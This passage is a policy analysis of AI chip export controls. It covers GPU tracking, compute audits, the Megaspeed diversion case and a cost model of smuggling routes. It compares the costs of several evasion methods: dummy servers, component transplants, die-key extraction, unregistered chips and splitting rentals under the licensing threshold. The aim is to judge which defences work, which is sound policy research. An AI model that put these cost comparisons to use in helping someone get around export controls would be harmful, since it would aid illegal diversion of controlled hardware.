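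Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 10 out of 1,000 sites hold decoys and all ten are idle. If 10% of the honest sites are idle too, an investigator who searches for idle sites will find 109, of which only 9% hold decoys. If half of the decoy owners run pointless work, the search will find 104 sites and the share will fall to 5%. Low use is a reason to ask an owner for an explanation, but not to accuse anyone.

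### Compute provisioning audits

Invoices and workload records are more useful than power readings because they involve people outside the operator's control. Avellar and Grunewald propose compute provisioning audits, which measure how much computing a cloud company supplies to each customer. An audit has four steps:

1. The company collects its records of which GPUs each customer used, along with bills and any data on utilisation or power.
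2. It calculates each customer's total computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of AI work.
3. It adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the result with the accelerator-hours it billed.
4. It sends the totals and supporting records to BIS or an accredited auditor twice a year.

The second step uses the formula

FLOP = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of accelerators.

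Utilisation here means the fraction of peak arithmetic speed that the customer achieved, not the fraction of time the GPU was busy. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in a number format common in AI training, so a customer using 8,000 of them for a year at 40% utilisation would perform about 10²⁶ FLOP. When the company cannot measure utilisation, Avellar and Grunewald would let it assume a default value or infer one from power use.

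The audits are meant to enforce limits on how much computing a customer may receive. Avellar and Grunewald do not propose them as a way of finding decoys, but the same records would help. Suppose the owner of the 8,000 GPUs says that customers rented 6,000 of them all year and the other 2,000 were idle. Several records then have to agree:

- The allocation logs should show about 52.6 million GPU-hours.
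- At $2 an hour, customers should have paid about $105 million.
- The GPUs should have drawn up to about 4.4 MW, with the idle ones accounting for 0.15 MW.

If the GPUs drew 5.6 MW, somebody was using the supposedly idle ones. If they drew 1 MW, the company probably billed for work that never happened.

The company could make the logs and the power readings agree by running pointless jobs under a false customer's name. The payments are harder to fake. A shell company would have to pay $105 million, and although the owner could secretly supply the money, the transfers would leave bank records and perhaps create a tax bill. An auditor could also ask the customer what it had done with the computing, and a plausible customer would need employees, products or research to show for it.

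This protection is much weaker if the owner secretly controls the customer, so auditors would have to find out who owns both companies, which can be difficult. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for the research organisation C4ADS, describes Megaspeed as having a web of ultimate owners who may have ties to China.

Splitting work among several cloud companies would also weaken the audits, because each company would see only part of a customer's use. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that cloud companies share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

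A company that uses all its GPUs for its own research has no customers to bill. For such cases, Scher and Thiergart describe compute accounting. The data centre records its chips' work, and a verifier checks parts of the record, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs. The data centre then tries to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. For example, 8,000 GPUs provide about 70 million GPU-hours in a year. If the verified jobs took 65 million, the remaining 5 million would equal about 570 GPUs working all year.

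A verifier can use the same accounts to look for decoys by checking whether the company produced more than its registered GPUs could have. Suppose its models and services would have taken 100 million GPU-hours, but its registered GPUs could have supplied only 70 million. The gap might be due to hidden chips, but also to legally rented ones or to software more efficient than the verifier assumed. Rerunning declared jobs would also help here, because pointless work on decoys would not reproduce the company's real models.

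### Megaspeed's missing capacity

Megaspeed, which rents out GPUs from data centres in Southeast Asia, is the most prominent case of a buyer whose purchases exceeded its visible capacity. Much of what is publicly known about it comes from Bloomberg. According to Cryptopolitan's summary, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025), customs records showed that the company imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. The shipments contained 136,000 GPUs, more than half of them from the Blackwell generation.

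When Nvidia's staff visited the company's data centres, they saw only a few thousand Blackwell GPUs. If that means 5,000, they saw at most about 7% of the Blackwell GPUs in the customs records. Nvidia said it had also inspected separate warehouses and confirmed that the hardware had not gone to China, but would not say whether the stored GPUs made up the difference. In mid-November 2025 it said the GPUs were "where they are supposed to be". A month later it said it had identified "substantially" all of them.

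The available power also seems too low to run all 136,000 GPUs. Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that Bridge Data Centres had set aside 68.4 MW for Megaspeed in Malaysia, by far the company's largest site. At 1.25 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of the server, that would run about 55,000 GPUs, and all 136,000 would need 170 MW. Blackwell GPUs use more power than this calculation assumes, so the real shortfall was probably larger. However, Megaspeed had other sites, and GPUs in storage need no power.

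Megaspeed also had an innocent reason to stockpile. It bought most of its Nvidia processors in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start. Any buyer might have rushed to beat that deadline, even without a data centre ready. Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company alleged to have helped China* says that BIS inspectors who visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre in late 2024 reportedly found servers and GPUs still sealed in their crates. This equipment might have been awaiting shipment to China or installation at the data centre.

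Megaspeed's staffing and finances also looked odd. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported that only two employees were at the Singapore office on one weekday, though most of the company's operations were in Malaysia. Thairath Online notes that the company had limited cash and did not explain how it paid for the chips. Loans or advance payments from customers could have funded the purchases, and an auditor could ask to see the contracts.

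Later reporting raised doubts about the lists that inspectors would need. According to Stanciuc's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, the count Nvidia gave US officials of the chips Megaspeed had bought through server makers was 50,000 too low. An inspector relying on it would not have known to look for the uncounted chips. Two of the eight data-centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment on the operators' statements.

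The customs records also show Megaspeed importing the 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to the company. Nvidia says the US government has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components to Megaspeed, but complete chips worth $787 million seem far too many to be spare parts.

The US government confirmed in November 2026 that Megaspeed was under criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had found no evidence of diversion. No court has decided whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, though prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that one defendant acted partly on Megaspeed's behalf.

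*Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) reports that two Chinese firms installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Megaspeed's founder. *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026) adds that Bloomberg traced one GB300 rack to the server maker Gigabyte. The firm that had pledged the rack as security for a loan described its ties to Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation". A GB300 rack holds 72 GPUs, so even if this one had come through Megaspeed, it would explain almost none of the gap.

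None of this shows that Megaspeed kept decoys. Its visible GPUs seem to have been in real use, since it rented capacity at many of its sites to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. But if the smuggling allegations are true, that legitimate business would have made very large orders look reasonable, as decoys would.

The case also shows that outsiders can start comparing purchases with capacity without the owner's help. Bloomberg used customs records compiled by a commercial data company. Researchers make similar comparisons for legitimate companies. Epoch AI, a research group, for example, estimates how many chips the AI company xAI owns from the capacity of its operating data centres. The check is a single-buyer version of comparing the number of chips made with the number accounted for.

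An order much larger than the buyer's data centres can hold can create legal risk for the seller even before anyone finds a missing chip. A letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren to Nvidia, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), quotes BIS guidance on "red flags", abnormal circumstances that suggest an improper buyer or destination. Under that guidance, a seller who goes ahead when red flags "cannot be explained or justified" risks being found to have had the "knowledge" that would make the sale a violation. Such an oversized order would seem to be a red flag.

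### Privacy and commercial objections

One of the main arguments for pinging a GPU is that it reveals almost nothing about what the GPU is doing. Checks for decoys lack this privacy advantage. Avellar and Grunewald rate provisioning audits as relatively invasive, and a cloud company would have good reasons to resist them.

A cloud company's customer list and prices are valuable to competitors. Usage records could also reveal that a customer is about to release a large model or is running out of money. Nvidia would be an especially awkward auditor because it allocates chips among the same cloud companies. Foreign customers may also object to a US agency holding their records, particularly if their own country's privacy laws apply.

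One reply is to collect less information. Avellar and Grunewald would limit audits to customers above a certain level of use in high-risk countries. An independent auditor could inspect the invoices and report only whether the totals agree. But when one customer rents most of a site, totals give it little protection, because the site's total is close to that customer's own use.

Workload records are harder to protect. Some cloud companies use confidential computing to prevent themselves from seeing their customers' work, so they could not describe it to an auditor. Scher and Thiergart suggest rerunning sample jobs in a data centre that all parties trust not to leak secrets, but they say this would be very difficult. For export controls, the customer could instead show its records directly to the auditor, without giving copies to the cloud company or BIS.

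Another reply is to ask for sensitive records only when less intrusive ones are inconsistent. Customs data, electricity contracts and the size of a building reveal little about any customer. CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS already uses trade and licensing data to look for diversion. The agency may have no reason to see a company's invoices if it has bought 8,000 GPUs and has power for 8,000. But a company with the same power supply that has bought 50,000 should have to show where the other 42,000 are before it can buy more.

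That approach would spare most honest companies, but it would miss a careful smuggler whose hidden chips never appeared in the company's purchase records. The registered site would look normal, so BIS would need informants, intelligence or a discrepancy in the manufacturer's records to find those chips.

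## When substitution is the cheapest way round tracking

A smuggler who wants computing power in China will use dummies, transplants or false labels only when they are the cheapest option. Blocking one form of substitution may therefore only move the smuggling to the next cheapest route, which may need no substitute at all.

### The cost of one diverted chip

The expected cost of getting round the controls, per usable chip, is roughly

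*C* = *F*/*N* + *v* + *pL*.

- *F* is the fixed cost of a method, such as setting up a front company or learning to extract keys.
- *N* is the number of usable chips the smuggler obtains with it.
- *v* is the cost that recurs for each chip, including freight, brokers, substitutes and an allowance for chips ruined along the way.
- *p* is the probability that the authorities detect the diversion.
- *L* is the expected loss per chip if they do, allowing for the chance that the smuggler escapes punishment.

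*C* excludes the manufacturer's price, which the smuggler pays on any route. Smuggling is profitable only if *C* is lower than the premium that Chinese buyers pay over that price.

Suppose a front company in Johor buys 1,000 GPUs at $25,000 each, sends them to China and leaves dummy servers in a warehouse. Setting up the company and the warehouse costs $500,000. Brokers and freight cost $1,800 per GPU, and an eighth of a dummy server costs $200. The chance of detection is 25%. The fine is twice the value of the goods, or $50,000 per GPU, but the authorities manage to collect it only half the time, so *L* is $25,000. Then

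*C* = $500,000/1,000 + $2,000 + 0.25 × $25,000 = $8,750.

The set-up, freight and dummy costs are invented, but there is some evidence for the other inputs. The 25% comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which uses it as a central guess for the share of smuggled computing power that journalists or authorities have detected. The guess is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch AI considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Such detection often comes after the chips have arrived, because catching a repeat smuggler can reveal earlier shipments.

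Civil penalties can reach $374,474 per violation, according to the Compute Law Blog. US law allows a fine of twice the transaction's value instead if that is higher, as it would be for a large shipment. The assumption that penalties are collected half the time is a guess, but collection can clearly fail. Chang, one of the three men first charged in the Supermicro case, is still a fugitive.

### Volumes and prices

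Epoch AI estimated the volume of smuggling by the end of 2025 in two ways. One method added up the alleged diversions and adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, which gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many H100s). The other multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each was likely to sell, which gave 700,000.

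Epoch AI combined them and estimated 660,000, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. Counted as chips, the median is 466,000 for 2024 and 2025, close to the more than 450,000 that Tavenner cites.

Trade statistics also suggest a large flow. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At about $31,000 per GPU, the average implied by Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case, the gap would cover roughly 100,000 GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis has a higher estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That would be over 900,000 GPUs at 1.6 kilowatts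 each, including cooling, but the estimate is a year more recent than Epoch AI's.

Most publicly alleged smuggling is on a very large scale. Epoch AI's list of diversion cases contains about 157,000 chips, of which the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases account for about 130,000. Courts have not decided either case, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. Still, if large operations dominate, a defence that raises only the fixed cost *F* will do little, because the smuggler can spread that cost over tens of thousands of chips.

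Epoch AI puts resale prices in China at about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, or a premium of $12,500 to $25,000 on a $25,000 GPU. Individual deals vary more. In one, about 2,000 chips worth $50 million sold for $103 million, a premium of just over 100%. In another, 4,800 chips worth $180 million sold for $230 million, a premium of 28%. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) describes a third smuggler who reportedly handled servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per GPU.

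These deals date from 2024 and 2025. Premiums on some models are probably higher now, since the price of an A100 server in China had risen as much as threefold by mid-2026. At the older premiums, the dummy scheme in Johor would make a profit of $3,750 to $16,250 per GPU.

### Four tracking regimes

The same formula can compare several routes under four kinds of tracking:

1. Paper records and labels only.
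2. Signatures from a key on a part that someone can separate from the GPU, such as a security chip on its board.
3. Signatures from a key in the compute die.
4. Die keys, together with performance tests and complete production records.

The table uses the same 1,000 GPUs, $500,000 set-up cost, $1,800 for brokers and freight, and $25,000 loss as before. *p* is 1 if the tracking would expose a route and 0.25 otherwise. The other costs are as follows.

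- A component transplant costs $4,700 more per GPU: $2,800 for the work, $1,250 for ruined GPUs and $650 for a spare board.
- Extracting keys from dies costs $5 million to develop and $7,000 per GPU, mostly for GPUs ruined in the process.
- Unregistered chips cost an extra $6,000 each, which pays front buyers to obtain them before anyone records where they should be.

| Route | Labels only | Separable key | Die key | Die key, tests and full records |
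|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | $27,300 | $27,300 | $27,300 | $27,300 |
| Dummies | **$8,750** | $27,500 | $27,500 | $27,500 |
| Component transplant | $13,250 | **$13,250** | $32,000 | $32,000 |
| Extracted key | $20,550 | $20,550 | $20,550 | $38,050 |
| Unregistered chips | $14,550 | $14,550 | **$14,550** | $33,300 |

Bold marks the cheapest form of evasion wherever at least one costs less than no disguise. The last figure for extracted keys includes $17,500 for a year's rental of a real accelerator to pass the performance tests.

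Under the first regime, dummies are the cheapest option because they cost almost nothing and labels are easy to copy. This was evident before the Supermicro case. Allen's *Written Testimony* to a House committee quotes a December 2024 investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers who knew an inspection was coming had duplicated the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other equipment. A shell company that plans to disappear may not bother with dummies, since it has little to lose if an inspector finds an empty warehouse. Dummies are more useful to a buyer who wants to keep ordering from the same supplier.

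Once the registry requires a signature, a dummy no longer works and a component transplant becomes the cheapest option. However, it is only $1,300 cheaper than using unregistered chips, and that saving would disappear if front buyers charged less than $4,700 per GPU. Smugglers might then skip transplants. The evidence suggests they would, since prosecutors have described schemes to ship GPUs under false names, but nobody has documented a transplant of a data-centre GPU to deceive a registry.

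Putting the key in the die defeats the transplant, which is the main reason to bind identity there. Extracting the key then costs about $6,000 more per GPU than finding unregistered chips. The difference shrinks as the number of GPUs grows. Extraction would cost about $70,000 per GPU for 100 GPUs, but $15,600 per GPU for 10,000, only $1,500 more than unregistered chips.

Under the fourth regime, every route costs more than $25,000, the highest usual premium. Performance tests make an extracted key much less useful, and complete records mean that a chip that would otherwise have gone unregistered shows up as missing. Both defences are needed to keep every route above the premium. With tests alone, unregistered chips would still be available at $14,550, and with complete records alone, the cheapest route would cost $20,550.

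Complete records would have to show who really ordered each chip. Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC, according to CSIS. A factory record could list all of those chips accurately and still give the wrong customer. The US licensing rule of November 2026 partly addresses this. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule leaves factories with fewer ways to show that advanced chips from unapproved designers fall outside the strictest controls.

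No technical defence can compensate for a low *L*. If the authorities could impose an expected loss of only $10,000 per GPU, sending chips to China undisguised would cost $12,300 under all four regimes, slightly less than even the lower premium. A smuggler gains from using a substitute only if it costs less than the reduction in *pL* that it brings. In the table, cutting *p* from 1 to 0.25 saves $18,750, so a substitute that costs more than that is not worth using.

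A government buyer might ignore these limits. If it wanted the chips for military research, it might be willing to pay $50,000 above the manufacturer's price. The fourth regime could still reduce how many chips it got, but not by making them unprofitable, since the buyer would not be seeking a profit.

### Routes that need no substitute

Until recently, a Chinese company could avoid all these costs by renting GPUs abroad. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) called remote access "a path of least resistance" for companies that could not import chips.

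Renting was also competitive on price. At $2 an hour, renting a GPU for three years costs about $52,600. A smuggled one would cost $37,500 to $50,000, plus about $3,400 for electricity, and the buyer would still need a data centre and staff. The buyer would have a used GPU at the end, but would risk seizure, which a legal renter would not. For many companies, renting legally would have been much less trouble than diverting a chip and leaving a substitute in Johor.

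Owning a data centre abroad was less straightforward. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) noted in June that the US licence requirement for advanced chips already covered companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, even when the chips went to another country.

The November rule restricts the rental route once a data centre provides "significant" computing to such companies, which means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it about 16,000 units. The threshold is therefore equivalent to

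12,000,000 / 16,000 = 750 H100s.

If those H100s ran for a year at 40% of peak speed, they would perform about 10²⁵ operations. Morrison Foerster note that the threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked" ones that share work and data as a unified whole. It also applies when an existing data centre changes its use, even if the chips' current holder had no part in the original export. Data centres already over the threshold when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days to obtain a licence.

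A Chinese company could still try to rent up to 7,500 H100s in total from ten unrelated data centres, each below the threshold. Training one large model that way would be hard without connecting the sites, which might make them count as linked. But a company can run copies of a model it has already trained at separate sites. SemiAnalysis thinks Chinese AI companies may move training to China and keep running their finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers have delayed or cancelled since the rule.

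The rule could make smuggling more attractive. If Chinese companies want to train more models at home, they will need more chips there, which may raise the premium on smuggled chips. At a premium of $40,000, every route in the table would be profitable, even under the fourth regime. Tracking and rental controls therefore need to be considered together.

Lawful imports could have the opposite effect. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed applications to export H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. Among other conditions, exporters must have the chips independently tested in the United States and certify that enough are available there (Baker McKenzie, *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing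 had not approved large-scale imports. That is more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled in two years. If Beijing let them in, the premium on smuggled H100s and H200s would probably fall, though buyers might still pay extra for the Blackwell chips that remain banned.

Domestic chips are the other alternative, but they are in short supply. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports chip tracking, says Huawei can make only 200,000 AI chips a year, compared with estimated annual Chinese demand of 1.8 million for Nvidia's H20 alone. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained with Chinese chips. These figures may already be out of date. Some China experts also argue in Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* (2026) that nobody would need to smuggle on this scale if comparable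 Chinese chips were available. Chinese chips could replace some smuggled ones without being as good as Nvidia's, provided that the performance gap was smaller than the price gap.

### How substitution affects CSET's simulation

CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated, for each one, the cost of pings and inspections and the number of diverted chips each should detect. Inspections were never expected to detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings.

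CSET's summary of the cost study does not mention substitutes. If the simulation left them out, running millions of scenarios would not correct the omission, because none of the scenarios would include substitution. The effect on the result would depend on the substitute.

Suppose that without substitutes, pings detect *k* times as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections. Let *a* be the share of diverted chips whose substitutes fool a ping, and *b* the share whose substitutes fool an inspector. Pings remain the better value as long as

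*k*(1 − *a*) > 1 − *b*.

Suppose *k* = 5. If smugglers use dummies and inspectors only read labels, *a* is close to 0 and *b* is close to 1. Pings then have an even larger advantage, provided that the verifier follows up on devices that never reply. If smugglers leave the GPUs' security chips in Johor and the registry accepts the chips' signatures, *a* might be 0.9. An inspector who opened the servers and tested the GPUs could still catch every substitute, so *b* would be 0. The inequality would then be false (0.5 > 1), and inspections would be twice as good per dollar.

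CSET's finding should therefore be most reliable where the key is in the die, because a simple transplant would not fool the ping there and an evader would have to extract the key. Neither method would find unregistered chips hidden elsewhere, so a simulation that left out those chips would overstate how well both work in practice.

A few inspections would also make pings harder to cheat. If smugglers knew nobody would ever open a server, they could choose whichever substitute was best at answering pings. Even occasional visits would force them to prepare for both pings and inspections, which would increase *v* or *p*.

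### Honest owners and organised smugglers

Chip companies object that tracking would burden legitimate business. Transformer reported that in July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, another industry group, told Congress that the Chip Security Act's "burdensome" requirements could cost too much without achieving their purpose. They wanted a full review of technical feasibility before any legislation.

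The cost argument against pings is weak. Avellar and Grunewald's yearly cost for the landmark network, spread over a million GPUs, is $2.50 to $12.50 per GPU, at most 0.05% of a $25,000 price. The owner's staff would also have to deal with failed checks, which could cost much more than the network if the system were badly designed. The cost argument is stronger against sealed enclosures, frequent inspections and audits of customers' computing, which impose real costs on every honest owner.

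Another objection is that organised smugglers will adapt. Hoefer argues that they could route pings through proxy networks or disable them with relative ease. But disabling a ping gives investigators a lead, and a proxy cannot make a distant GPU seem close unless it has the GPU's key. Smugglers have adapted to cruder tracking, though. Citing Reuters, BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* reports that Chinese buyers were already searching shipments for hidden tracking devices and removing them. Such a search adds very little to the cost of a $300,000 server.

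A check is still useful after smugglers adapt to it if their next route costs more. In the table, the cheapest route costs $8,750 with labels, $13,250 with a separable key and $14,550 with a key in the die. Either kind of key would make smuggling unprofitable at a premium of $12,500, but not at $25,000. Cheap, imperfect tracking would therefore stop some of the less profitable deals, but smugglers earning a high premium would carry on at a lower profit. That benefit seems worth $12.50 a year per GPU, but it would not justify putting every GPU in a sealed enclosure.

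The order in which governments add defences also affects the burden on honest owners. Performance tests interrupt the work of every tracked GPU, and smugglers can ignore them as long as unregistered chips are easy to find. Governments should improve records first, since this requires little of honest owners. CNAS (2025) recommended that BIS require notification of every export, re-export and change of ownership of a controlled chip. That requirement would miss chips sold to front buyers within the United States, unless manufacturers registered those chips too.
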